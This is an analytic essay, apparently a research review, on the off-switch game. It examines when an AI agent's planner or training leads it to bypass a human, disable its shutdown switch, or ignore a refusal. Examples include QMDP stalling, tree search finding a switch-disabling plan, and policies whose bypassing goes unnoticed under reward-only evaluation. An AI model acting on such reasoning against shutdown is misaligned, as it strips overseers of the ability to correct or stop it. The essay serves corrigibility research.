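Neth argues in the off-switch paper that advanced AI agents will have doubts of this kind. Even approximate updating is NP-hard in general, and with continuous quantities there may be no algorithm for exact updating. A sophisticated agent would also realize that it is a physical system whose updating could malfunction. Whether existing language models update coherently is an empirical question, but Neth's argument requires only that an agent think it might update badly.

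An agent may also follow a different decision theory, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. An agent like this may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. A referee suggested to Neth that people could choose not to build such agents. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk themselves and may want AI agents to be too.

### Replies on behalf of the theorem

A defender of the off-switch theorem can answer that it needs weaker assumptions than Good's theorem. Bypassing yields U and waiting for a rational human yields max(U, 0), so waiting does at least as well whatever U is. A decision theory will therefore never rank bypassing strictly higher if it never prefers an option that does worse in some cases and better in none. Theories that emphasize the worst outcomes meet this condition. The agent described earlier, which judges each choice by its worst expected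 value over a set of distributions, will also never rank bypassing strictly higher, because the inequality holds under every distribution in the set.

This reply works only if the human's answer takes effect automatically. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that gathering information before acting is rational only when it makes one's act depend on the answer to a question. Waiting in the off-switch game does this. Neth accepts in a footnote that this version of the game differs from one in which the robot first hears the answer and then decides. If the answer takes effect automatically, the robot's reason for refusing to wait would be that the answer might be misleading. If the robot decides after hearing the answer, it might refuse to wait because it expects the information to do harm.

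The defender can also weaken the requirement that the robot update perfectly. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to agents that learn from uncertain evidence, such as a half-heard reply. Skyrms shows that the agent only has to trust its later self, whatever rule it uses to update. This means that if it found out now that it would later give some claim a probability of 0.7, it would give the claim 0.7 now.

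Suppose the gambler in the horse race misreads the forecast one time in five. If he takes his reading at face value, he loses an average of $0.05 by listening to the forecast. If he allows for the misreading, he gives the favored horse a 65 percent chance, sees that neither bet is worth making and loses nothing. A rough method of updating is therefore good enough if the agent corrects for its roughness. Neth could respond that the agent shouldn't be certain it will make the correction either.

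Neth's second objection is harder to answer, because it applies even when all the assumptions of Good's theorem hold. In the hotel example, the assistant's belief about the value of the booking is uniform between −10 and 90. The user's answer might misrepresent her preference, with probability p, because she is lying or deceiving herself or because the assistant misheard her. Waiting is worth 40.5 − 41p, compared with 40 for booking outright, so the assistant books without asking once p is above about 1.2 percent.

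At p = 2 percent, the assistant would still be willing to listen. But if it heard a refusal and were free to ignore it, it would calculate that booking was worth 2.8 on average and book anyway. Good's theorem guarantees that this assistant will never give up expected value to avoid hearing the user's answer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the answer will affect what the assistant does.

Whether the assistant defers now depends on its prior belief. Neth considers this a serious problem, because the game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, and a good prior over people's preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. He uses Russell's example of a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that is confident in the plan and slightly doubtful about people's answers would go ahead without asking. Neth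 adds that deferring most of the time isn't enough, because a single failure to defer could be catastrophic when the action is irreversible.

### Exact planning with the wrong reward function

A robot that calculates perfectly can also lose its reason to obey because its model of the reward is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs examples in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework from which the off-switch game comes. A hidden parameter, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines whether a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human. A safe action is always worth 1. The robot knows these probabilities, but in 10 percent of cases a programmer has put the wrong sign in its reward function. In those cases, it values the risky action at 2 or 54.

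Both numbers are larger than 1, so nothing the human could reveal about the parameter would change the faulty robot's choice. It takes the risky action even if she tells it to shut down. The action is actually worth −50 in half of the faulty cases, or 5 percent of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to her expected payoff. She can never gain more than 2, so no strategy makes her expected payoff positive.

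Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown instruction solves this version of the problem and gives the human an expected value of 0.9. This fix fails if the robot can take a route that gives her no chance to issue the instruction. The faulty robot sees no possible benefit in letting her stop it, so it would rate waiting and bypassing her equally if it thought she was perfectly rational. But it assumes that she occasionally acts at random, so it strictly prefers to bypass her, and more computation would only make it more certain of that choice.

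Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on all of the robot's prior and reward function being right. He recommends a small module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that can override the rest of the system, and a robot with no incentive to remove it. He leaves open how to ensure the robot has no such incentive. One method he examines gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expects from carrying on. The robot then keeps the button if avoiding it has a small disadvantage, but will avoid it for even a trivial benefit.

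Benavoli and colleagues propose a model in which a shutdown instruction has absolute priority over the robot's other tasks, so no finite gain on a task could justify evading it. No error in the estimated value of a task, however large, would then be enough to make the robot disobey. But the robot would still have to recognize which of its actions count as evasion.

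## Search that stops before the human answers

A shared belief gives the robot a reason to wait only if its planner computes how the human would respond to each possible U. Tree search, a common way of planning several moves ahead, does this by simulation. If the simulation omits her response or gets it wrong, the robot can lose its reason to wait even though its belief about U is correct.

### Simulating the human

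Researchers often model planning under uncertainty as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent makes a series of decisions without seeing the full state of the world and learns about that state from its observations. In the off-switch game, the hidden state is U and the observation is the human's answer.

Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced POMCP, a tree search for POMDPs that needs only a simulator of the world. (The assistant in *AssistanceZero* also plans with a tree search.) In the off-switch game, each simulation would go like this:

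1. Draw a possible value of U from the robot's belief.
2. Pick a first move, such as waiting or bypassing, and simulate what follows, including the human's response.
3. At the search limit, estimate the value of whatever lies beyond it.
4. Add the result to the running average for the first move.

During the search, the robot mostly tries first moves with high averages, but it adds a bonus of c√(log N/n) to each average so that it doesn't abandon a move after a few unlucky results. Here N is the number of simulations so far, n is the number that began with that move, and c is a constant. After the last simulation, the robot chooses whichever first move has the highest average.

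Suppose μ and σ are both 1. Acting at once is worth 1, and waiting is worth 1.083. The search computes 1.083 for waiting if its simulated human allows the action when the sampled U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

A cruder planner might simulate her answer as a coin flip. The action then goes ahead in half of the simulations, whatever U is, so the planner values waiting at 0.5. A rational human would stop the action 16 percent of the time. Matching that rate isn't enough to fix the estimate if the simulated answers are still independent of U, because the planner then values waiting at 0.84.

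| How the search handles the human's answer | Estimated value of waiting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer depends on the sampled U | 1.083 | Wait |
| The search stops before she answers and uses the mean of U | 1 | Tie |
| She stops 16% of actions, regardless of U | 0.84 | Bypass |
| She flips a coin | 0.5 | Bypass |

More simulations don't help in the last two cases, because the averages only settle closer to the wrong numbers.

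Both cases involve the earlier mistake of assuming that the human's decision doesn't depend on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as replacing her decision with a chance node, a point in the tree where the outcome is random. They compare it with earlier work by Soares and colleagues, who tried to modify an agent's goals so that it would accept being switched off, but could at best make it indifferent.

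### Stopping too early

The second row of the table describes a search that reaches its limit just after the robot announces the action. The robot has learned nothing by then, so the mean of U is still 1, and a planner that uses the mean as its estimate values waiting at 1, the same as bypassing. Any discount on later rewards therefore makes the planner prefer bypassing. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, it values waiting at 0.99. An exact planner would still wait at any discount factor above 0.923.

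The search could stop at the same point and still value waiting correctly if its estimate there were the average of max(U, 0) over the belief. Search depth matters less than whether the estimate includes the effect of the human's answer.

Even when the search reaches the human's answer, its estimates are noisy. Each POMCP simulation tries only one first move, so the averages for waiting and bypassing come from different samples, and the shared-sample guarantee doesn't apply. With 100 simulations of each move, the robot has a 26 percent chance of ranking bypassing first. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes about 1,400 simulations of each.

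Exploration adds a bias against waiting if the robot hears the answer and then makes the final choice itself. The search has to simulate that choice too, and it will sometimes try the wrong option. Waiting is worth 1.083 if the robot always chooses correctly, but −0.083 if it always acts after a refusal and stops after an approval. If 7.1 percent of the simulated final choices are wrong, the average for waiting drops to 1 and it loses its advantage over bypassing. Bypassing involves no later choice, so these errors don't lower its average.

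This bias shrinks as the search continues. Silver and Veness prove that POMCP's value estimates converge to the optimal values in any problem with a finite number of steps, with a bias proportional to log N/N. Their proof assumes that the robot's belief is correct, but POMCP represents the belief by a limited set of sampled states. After a real observation, it simulates from that set and keeps only the results that match the observation.

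Surprising refusals are a problem for this method. At z = 3, the robot gives a refusal a probability of only 0.13 percent, and a set of 1,000 sampled values has a 26 percent chance of containing no negative U. If the human then refuses, none of the robot's samples is consistent with the refusal. Silver and Veness deal with such shortages by adding new samples, for example by applying random noise to the old ones.

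### Assuming that the answer will come anyway

QMDP is a shortcut that avoids most of this search. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced it. The planner first works out how good each action would be if it could see the true state, which is a much easier problem. It then averages those values over its belief:

Q_QMDP(belief, action) = E[Q(state, action)]

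This approach assumes the agent is uncertain now but will be fully informed from the next step onward. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls the assumption strong and crude because it ignores any need to gather information.

QMDP chooses correctly in the basic off-switch game. If the robot waits, the human makes the next decision, and she actually knows U. The planner values waiting at E[max(U, 0)] = 1.083 and bypassing at 1, so it waits.

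The trouble starts when the robot has to do something to get the information. Suppose a question reduces the payoff by 0.01, and the answer arrives one step later, when rewards count for 0.99 as much. The robot can also pause for a step without telling the human anything. QMDP assumes that the robot will know U after either move, so it makes these estimates:

- Asking is worth 0.99 × 1.083 − 0.01 = 1.0625.
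- Pausing silently is worth 0.99 × 1.083 = 1.0725.
- Acting at once is worth 1.

The robot pauses, learns nothing, and is in the same position one step later, so it pauses again. It never asks or acts, so its actual payoff is 0. An exact planner would ask immediately, because pausing is worth at most 0.99 × 1.0625 = 1.052, the value of asking one step later.

When there is a deadline, this stalling leads the robot to bypass the human. If it has ten steps, it pauses for nine and then has no time left to ask a question. It can only act or switch itself off, and acting looks better on average, so it acts, for an expected payoff of 0.99^9 = 0.91.

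*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), a survey, notes that QMDP's estimate is an upper bound on the true value. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) adds that QMDP undervalues actions that gain information. In this example, QMDP gets the value of asking exactly right and overestimates only the value of pausing. It undervalues asking only relative to pausing, which looks just as informative and has a smaller penalty.

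The same error can make disabling the switch look attractive. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time. With the one-step delay, waiting for her is worth 1.061. QMDP values disabling the switch and deciding a step later at 1.072, because it assumes the robot will know U by then. If the robot has no other source of information, that plan is worth at most 0.99. An exact planner would wait, so QMDP's error reverses the decision.

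*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves that this problem occurs more generally. It considers actions that produce observations but that an agent with full knowledge would never take. For example, a robot that knew U would have no reason to ask a question that carried a penalty. Planners that rely on fully informed values never choose such actions, so they are suboptimal whenever the information is worth more than the penalty for getting it.

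An even simpler shortcut is to pick the most probable state and act as if it were certain. In the running example, the robot would plan with U = 1 alone, so waiting and bypassing would tie again. *Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) notes that an agent using this method may never take the actions that would change its belief and can get stuck in a poor state. The paper finds that QMDP makes better use of the belief but still doesn't favor actions that gain information.

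Some designers accept this limitation on purpose. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) uses QMDP for a robot that infers a user's goal and helps the user reach it, so the robot never tries to gather information. The paper defends this choice on the grounds that the user gives input continuously anyway, that QMDP is fast, and that people would probably find constant questions frustrating. A later paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), adds that such a robot won't oppose the user just to learn more.

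I think that defense works for an off-switch robot if the human watches it closely and objects without being asked, because a silent pause then gives her a chance to answer. The defense fails if she doesn't know what the robot is about to do, which is why waiting in the off-switch game includes announcing the action.

### When tree search turns into QMDP

A designer can end up with QMDP without choosing it. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) shows that this happens with a version of POMCP when observations are continuous.

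Ordinary POMCP gives each new observation its own branch. If observations are real numbers, no two simulations produce the same one, so every simulation starts a new branch and the tree never grows past its first layer. POMCP-DPW adds double progressive widening, which fixes this by limiting the number of branches and sending later simulations down existing ones.

The tree can now grow deeper, but each branch contains only the single state that produced its observation. Suppose the human answers the robot's question with a rating equal to U plus noise. One simulation draws U = −0.4 and produces a rating of 0.73. No other simulation produces exactly 0.73, so on that branch the planner makes the best choice for U = −0.4, as if the rating had revealed U perfectly.

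This planner's estimate of the payoff from hearing the rating doesn't depend on how noisy the rating is. If the noise had a standard deviation of 3, hearing the rating would raise the robot's expected payoff only from 1 to 1.0001, but the planner would still estimate 1.083. It would give the same estimate for a meaningless sensor reading. Since the planner treats every observation as if it revealed U, the robot has no reason to give up any payoff for a more accurate one.

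Sunberg and Kochenderfer prove that the value estimates of a slightly modified POMCP-DPW converge to the QMDP values. After n simulations with a maximum search depth of d, the two are very likely to differ by at most a constant divided by n^(1/(10d−7)). More computation therefore brings the estimates closer to the wrong values. The proof doesn't cover the unmodified algorithm, but that algorithm behaves in much the same way in experiments.

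In the Light Dark experiment, an agent has to reach position 0 and declare that it has arrived. The reward is 100 for a correct declaration, -100 for a wrong one, and -1 for each step. The agent sees its position clearly only near position 10, so a good strategy is to go there first, even if that means moving away from position 0. In another experiment, Sub Hunt, a submarine can find its target with active sonar, but this alerts the target and makes it harder to hit. Each planner had one second of computation per step.

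| Planner | Light Dark, average reward | Sub Hunt, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| QMDP | −6.4 | 28.0 |
| POMCP-DPW | −7.3 | 28.3 |
| POMCP with rounded observations | 61.1 | 28.0 |
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.2 | 77.4 |

Sunberg and Kochenderfer's fixes, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, keep many possible states on each branch and weight each state by how probable it makes the observation. In the rating example, the branch for 0.73 would contain many values of U, with more weight on those near 0.73. If the noise were large, the weights would be nearly equal, and the planner would treat the rating as weak evidence about U.

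Rounding the observations, so that different simulations can share a branch, worked best in Light Dark, where the observation is a single number. No level of rounding helped in Sub Hunt, where each observation is eight numbers. The original off-switch game avoids this problem because the human's answer has only two possible values. Replacing the button with free-form feedback lets the human say more but may bring the problem back.

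The repairs also aren't always worth using. In a lane-changing test where a car could learn about other drivers just by watching them, the planner DESPOT, which also keeps unweighted states, scored 36.0, compared with 30.9 for POMCPOW and 21.4 for PFT-DPW. A designer who tested only on tasks like this one would have a good reason to choose a planner that never gives up reward to gain information.

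Both repairs need a model of how probable each observation is in each state. Sunberg and Kochenderfer consider this a mild requirement, since robots commonly use such models to track their position. In the off-switch game, the robot must know how the human would reply for each value of U. If it modeled her reply as independent of U, all the weights would be equal and asking would look useless, as it does when she is modeled as a chance node.

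### What is proved about the repairs

The 2017 paper tested its repairs experimentally but did not establish their theoretical properties. In *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces*, Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019) compared two simple algorithms that differ mainly in whether they weight the sampled states. The unweighted one falls back to QMDP by the argument above, but they proved that the weighted one, POWSS, can get as close to the optimal policy as desired with enough samples.

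The probability that POWSS makes a large error is at most proportional to C^D × e^(−tC), where C is the number of samples per branch, D is the depth and t depends on the problem and the accuracy required. The first factor grows with depth because each additional branch can introduce an error, but for a fixed depth the second factor eventually shrinks faster than the first grows as C increases. POWSS expands every branch, so Lim and colleagues describe it as practical only for toy problems. *Think Fast and Far* (2026) notes that this kind of analysis doesn't cover continuous action spaces, because the planner has to try every action.

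Practical planners search selectively, which makes them harder to analyze. Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, give what they describe as the first probabilistic error bounds for this kind of search after a finite number of simulations. For continuous observations, their planner assigns each observation to the nearest reference point, so several simulations can share a branch.

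In their bound for discrete observations, typical errors shrink no faster than 1/√n, and the constants depend on the gap between the best action and the next best, which in the off-switch game is the margin. If the error were exactly σ/√n, reducing it to the margin would take about 140 simulations at z = 1 and about 7 million at z = 3.

### Ignoring answers to save time

Some planners deliberately skip observations. One is VOIMCP, which Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) propose in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*. It can plan each action either by considering every possible observation and how to respond to it, or by ignoring the observation and continuing with the average belief. The second method takes less computation, so VOIMCP favors it by reducing the estimated value of the first by a fraction κ.

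Suppose the robot would make the final choice itself after asking the human, with κ = 0.01 and σ = 1. At z = 1, the planner reduces the value of asking from 1.083 to 1.072. Acting is worth only 1, so the robot asks. At z = 2, the planner reduces the value of asking from 2.0085 to 1.988. Acting is worth 2, so the robot acts without asking. The robot stops asking when κ exceeds 0.077 at z = 1, 0.0042 at z = 2 or 0.00013 at z = 3.

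Laouar and colleagues prove that the loss from this shortcut is at most proportional to κ. That bound is on reward, and by the 2ε rule, a robot can stop deferring while losing almost no reward. Shrinking κ as the search continues removes the bias in the limit.

In experiments by Laouar and colleagues on three standard problems, VOIMCP earned more reward than the other planners tested. On one problem, a version that ignored every observation beat ordinary POMCP search because it could look further ahead with the same number of simulations. They caution that VOIMCP may keep ignoring observations when information is valuable but the search doesn't capture its value well. This could easily happen when a human rarely objects, but objects to something serious.

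### Whether deeper search helps

Searching further ahead fixes the mistake of stopping before the human answers, but it spreads the simulations over more histories. With three possible moves and two possible observations at each step, there are 6 possible histories after one step and 7,776 after five, so a budget of 10,000 simulations would provide little more than one for each five-step history.

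Even with unlimited computation, a deeper search may favor bypassing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about a plan in which the robot disables its switch, learns about U elsewhere and then decides. This plan takes several moves, so a shallow search can miss it.

Suppose again that μ = σ = 1, and that the human gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, which makes waiting worth 1.025. The robot could also read her records, which would reveal U exactly but reduce the payoff by 0.02. We ignore discounting. If the robot searches only one move ahead, it values disabling the switch at 1, the mean of U, so it waits. If it searches deeper, it finds that it could disable the switch, read the records and act only if U is positive. That plan is worth 1.083 − 0.02 = 1.063, more than waiting, so the robot disables the switch.

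An exact planner would also bypass the human, so this isn't a reversal. The shallow search deferred only because it missed the better plan. A designer could test the robot with little computation and see it wait every time, then give it more computation and find that it bypasses the human.

The robot could also leave the switch alone while it reads. This is just as good if the human won't interfere, but if there is a 1 percent chance that she switches the robot off before it finishes reading, disabling the switch first is better by about 0.01. In either case, once the robot knows U, it has no reason to ask someone who is wrong 5 percent of the time.

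Even imperfect records could make disabling the switch to read them worth as much as waiting for the human. If the records were free but gave only an estimate of U, with an error whose standard deviation was 1, as large as the robot's original uncertainty, both options would be worth about 1.025.

A rational human who answers immediately and with no loss of utility removes this incentive at every search depth, because no plan can do better than max(U, 0). But a slow answer is enough to restore it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, waiting three steps for the human's answer is worth 1.051, while disabling the switch and taking one step to consult free, perfect records is worth 1.072.

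## What reinforcement learning can teach a policy about waiting

A tree search needs a model of how the human will answer. Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that waits without using such a model or calculating the value of any option. To train this amortized policy, a designer builds a simulator with many humans who want different things, lets the robot act among them, and adjusts the policy toward whatever earned more reward.

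### How trial and error can replace a belief

In the earlier example, U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. In 1,000 training episodes, the simulator draws about 800 humans who benefit from the action and 200 whom it harms. If each human makes a remark before the robot moves, and 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second sound cheerful, the robot meets about 780 cheerful humans, 60 of whom the action would harm. With these cheerful humans, bypassing earns an average of 7.7 and waiting earns 9.2, so training favors waiting.

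The ratio of 60 in 780, or 1 in 13, is exactly the probability of harm that Bayes' rule gives after a cheerful remark. The average rewards therefore equal the values an exact planner would compute from an updated belief, even though the policy never calculates a probability.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, show that this holds generally. In their setup, each episode draws a hidden parameter θ from a distribution P(θ). In the off-switch game, θ would be what the human wants. Training looks for the policy π that minimizes the average loss

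Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) ℓ(π; τ)

where τ is the record of an episode and ℓ is the loss, such as the negative of the total reward. The policy sees only the history so far, so it can't treat two humans differently if they have produced the same history. The best it can do is choose the move with the highest average reward over all the humans who could have produced it, and these humans appear in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. A policy with memory that is optimal on average over the training tasks therefore behaves on those tasks as an exact Bayesian planner would, with the training mix as its prior belief. If the simulator contains too few humans who object, training produces the equivalent of an overconfident belief.

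The result describes the best possible policy. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds this policy, because whether it does depends on the network, its memory and the training method.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the claim on small problems with known optimal solutions. Four of their 14 tasks were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average payoffs. After training, recurrent networks earned almost the same reward as the optimal policy over 20 choices. But the bandit comparison measures only differences in reward, so a robot that always bypassed the human at z = 3 would score almost the same as the optimal policy.

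### How many episodes it takes to see the margin

At z = 2, the human stops the robot in 2.3 percent of episodes, and the margin is 0.0085σ. Whether training can detect such a small margin depends on how it compares the two moves.

Suppose first that the robot waits in n episodes and bypasses in n others, each with a newly drawn U. With σ = 1, the variance of the payoff is 1 for bypassing and 0.96 for waiting. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1.96/n). For the margin to be twice this standard error, n must be

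4 × 1.96 / 0.0085² ≈ 109,000

Now suppose that the simulator runs both moves on the same U. The difference in payoff is then max(U, 0) − U, which is 0 whenever the action is good and equals the harm avoided whenever it is bad. Its mean is Δ, and the mean of its square is (1 + z²)Φ(−z) − zφ(z). At z = 2, this gives a variance of 0.0057, so the number of episodes needed is

4 × 0.0057 / 0.0085² ≈ 316

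| z | Episodes the human would stop | Episodes of each move, separate draws of U | Episodes, both moves on the same U | Refusals among the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 1,000 | 40 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 109,000 | 316 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 55 million | 5,600 | 8 |

As with the planner that shared its samples, using the same U removes most of the noise, which comes from differences among good actions. The robot then needs only a few refusals, but the number of episodes it needs grows because refusals become rarer.

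Some training methods already make comparisons of this kind. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) train language models with GRPO to ask clarifying questions. GRPO generates several responses to the same request and compares their rewards. If the simulated user's intent stays fixed across the group, GRPO compares responses that ask with responses that don't in the same hidden situation.

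Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which can reverse what the robot learns. Suppose that waiting reduces the payoff by 0.001σ at z = 2. An exact planner would accept this loss because the expected benefit of waiting is 0.0085σ. In a group where U is positive, the rewards for waiting and bypassing differ only by 0.001σ, but dividing by the standard deviation makes that difference count as much as a serious harm in a group where U is negative. Good actions outnumber bad ones by 43 to 1, so training pushes the robot toward bypassing. Leaving out the division would fix this.

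A designer can also make refusals more common in the simulator. If U were negative in half of the training episodes at z = 2, the margin would rise from 0.0085σ to 0.19σ, and about 400 episodes of each move would be enough even with separate draws. This changes the prior that the robot learns, but waiting for a rational human is a best move under every prior if waiting itself loses no utility. If waiting loses utility, the robot will wait too often unless the designer gives the extra refusals less weight.

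### What a low average loss permits

Suppose training produces a policy whose average regret over the training situations is at most ε. (In the 2ε rule, ε was the largest error in a single estimate, while here it limits the average loss from the robot's choices.) Each reversal in a situation with a margin of at least m loses at least m. If such reversals make up a share p of all situations, they add at least pm to the average regret. Therefore pm ≤ ε, and

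p ≤ ε/m

With ε = 0.001σ and m = 0.0085σ, reversals where z is 2 or less can make up at most about 12 percent of situations. For margins of at least 0.083σ, the limit is 1.2 percent. If we include margins as small as 0.0004σ, ε/m is greater than 1, so the bound doesn't limit how common these reversals can be.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a related result, that when agents bet on predictions, low average regret limits how often they can choose the worse bet.

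The bound allows a policy that a designer would probably reject. Suppose z is spread evenly between 0 and 4 in training, and the robot waits when z is below 1.9 and bypasses the human when it is higher. The robot then bypasses the human in more than half of situations, but its average regret is only 0.00096σ, which is 0.05 percent of its average reward of about 2σ. A designer who watched only the reward would be unlikely to notice the bypassing.

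### Situations that training leaves out

Average regret weights each situation by how often it occurs in training. If one type of situation makes up a share f of training, a bound of ε on the overall average allows an average regret of up to ε/f within that type. With ε = 0.001σ, the policy could lose an average of 100σ each time it meets a situation that comes up once in 100,000 episodes. If a situation never comes up in training, the bound doesn't limit the loss there.

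The link to Bayesian planning doesn't help with new kinds of request either. Ortega and colleagues note that a trained network's accuracy on inputs it wasn't trained on depends on how well it generalizes. An exact planner could still compare waiting and bypassing under its belief, but a trained policy has no such calculation to use.

Even an optimally trained policy can be overconfident in an unfamiliar situation. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents treat new situations as if they knew the odds. The paper changes the training so that agents behave differently when they recognize that they lack knowledge, and reports success in simple decision experiments. An off-switch robot could use this ability to wait when a request is unlike anything in training, provided it recognizes that the request is unfamiliar.

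*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) presents a benchmark for a harder version of the problem. An agent has to learn when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert, but it never interacts with an expert during training, and its environment changes at test time. The agent can't learn the value of waiting from experience of waiting, so it needs some other sign that a situation is beyond its ability.

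### A policy that stops waiting stops learning about it

Reinforcement learning usually updates the estimated value of only the action the robot took. In the training method that Ortega and colleagues describe, for example, the loss at each step depends only on the value of the chosen action. A robot that stops waiting therefore gets no new evidence about the value of waiting.

Suppose the robot already knows that bypassing is worth 2σ at z = 2, and it has tried waiting 100 times. Waiting is worth 2.0085σ, but the average of 100 payoffs has a standard error of 0.098σ, so there is about a 47 percent chance that the average falls below 2σ. If it does, and the robot always picks the move with the higher estimate, the robot will never wait again and its estimate will stay too low. If the robot instead overestimates waiting, it will keep waiting, and the new payoffs will correct the estimate.

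The usual remedy is to make the robot explore. Ortega and colleagues start training with random moves and gradually reduce the randomness, so that the robot can estimate the value of moves that look bad at first. Another method keeps a fixed rate of random moves. If a robot chooses at random between waiting and bypassing in 10 percent of episodes and bypasses in the rest, it waits in 5 percent of all episodes. At z = 2, with a new U in each episode, it would need about 1.1 million episodes to detect the margin at two standard errors.

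Methods that compare groups of responses also need exploration. Li and colleagues generate five responses per request. Suppose an off-switch robot is trained this way, with U fixed within each group, and waits 1 percent of the time. Only 4.9 percent of groups contain both moves, and U is negative in only 2.3 percent of those, so the robot learns about the benefit of waiting from about one group in 900. If it waited half the time, it would learn from one in 47.

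In a simulator, the designer knows U and can avoid the problem. After an episode in which the robot bypassed the human, the designer can calculate what waiting would have earned and train on both payoffs. This is harder with real people, because a refusal shows that they disliked the action but not how much harm it would have done.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) uses records of how useful earlier human interventions were to train a robot's policy for requesting help. In simulation and in a study with real users, the policy reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices better support without making experts perform worse. But such records can show the benefit of an intervention only where somebody intervened. If earlier robots never asked about some type of action, a new policy can't learn from their records whether to ask about it.

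### Whether trained agents learn to ask

Recent experiments mostly concern language models that ask questions or explore, rather than robots with an off switch. They test whether reward alone leads an agent to seek information.

Language models often start out exploring too little. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that reinforcement learning on a model's own written reasoning increased exploration in bandit problems and tic-tac-toe.

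Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model without a bonus for exploring. In a three-armed bandit problem, they kept the payoffs fixed for a random number of rounds before drawing new ones. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect knowledge, the agent scored 0.70 when the payoffs lasted 30 rounds on average, but 0.04 when they changed every round. It also scored about zero when its memory was cut from 1,024 tokens (units of text) to 32. Information was worth gathering only if the agent could remember it and use it later.

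The training data in that experiment came from uniformly random moves, so the agent couldn't give up on an option too early to learn about it. The results show that reward can teach exploration when the data already cover every move, but not that a robot choosing its own moves would collect such data.

Information often becomes useful long after the agent gathers it, so training also has to connect the later reward to the earlier gathering. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave an agent three attempts at each task and credited the earlier attempts with part of the reward from later ones. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, this raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. Sokoban hides nothing from the player,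 so the method must improve something besides the search for hidden facts.

An agent also has to use the answers well. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to question a simulated patient, rewarding only the correct final answer. The reward rose during training, but the questions didn't obtain more information and sometimes obtained less. The trained model also depended less on the patient's replies. Replacing them all with "Unknown" lowered its score from 61 to 55.5, compared with a drop from 41.25 to 30.5 for the untrained model.

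Zou and colleagues explain this as a trap. If a model uses answers poorly, good questions don't raise its reward, so training doesn't encourage it to ask them. If it asks poor questions, it gets few useful answers to practice on. They prove, under several technical assumptions, that a model weak at both skills improves slowly at both and needs many training steps to escape. When they kept the questions and answers the same but had a stronger reasoner interpret the answers, informative questions correlated much more strongly with reward, which supports their explanation.

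The original off-switch game avoids this problem, but the problem returns if the robot makes the final choice after hearing the human's answer. At z = 2, a robot that gets this choice wrong 1 percent of the time earns an average of 1.988σ from asking and 2σ from bypassing her. Training would then teach it to stop asking, so it would lose the practice it needs to handle her answers better.

Zou and colleagues address the problem by marking individual steps as helpful or unhelpful and shifting credit toward the helpful ones, without changing the final reward. On one task where a model infers a user's preferences, this raised the score from 18 to 80. The score dropped to 40 when they randomly reversed 10 percent of the marks but was 65 when they reversed 20 percent, so results probably vary a good deal between training runs.

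Li and colleagues add two rewards for the act of asking. The first measures how much the user's reply helped by comparing the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer with and without that reply. The second is a bonus or penalty of 0.3, depending on whether the model asked and whether human annotators had labeled the request as ambiguous. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on questions about financial tables.

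| Reward during training | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when the request is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Plus reward for useful replies | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Plus bonus for asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Plus both | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The reward for useful replies has little effect on its own because it gives no signal unless the model asks a question, and the model never asked any before reinforcement learning began. The bonus accounts for most of the effect, but someone must label in advance which requests call for a question. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

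In the off-switch game, a bonus for waiting would add to the margin. At z = 3, a bonus of 0.01σ is 26 times the margin, so almost all of the robot's incentive to wait would come from the bonus.

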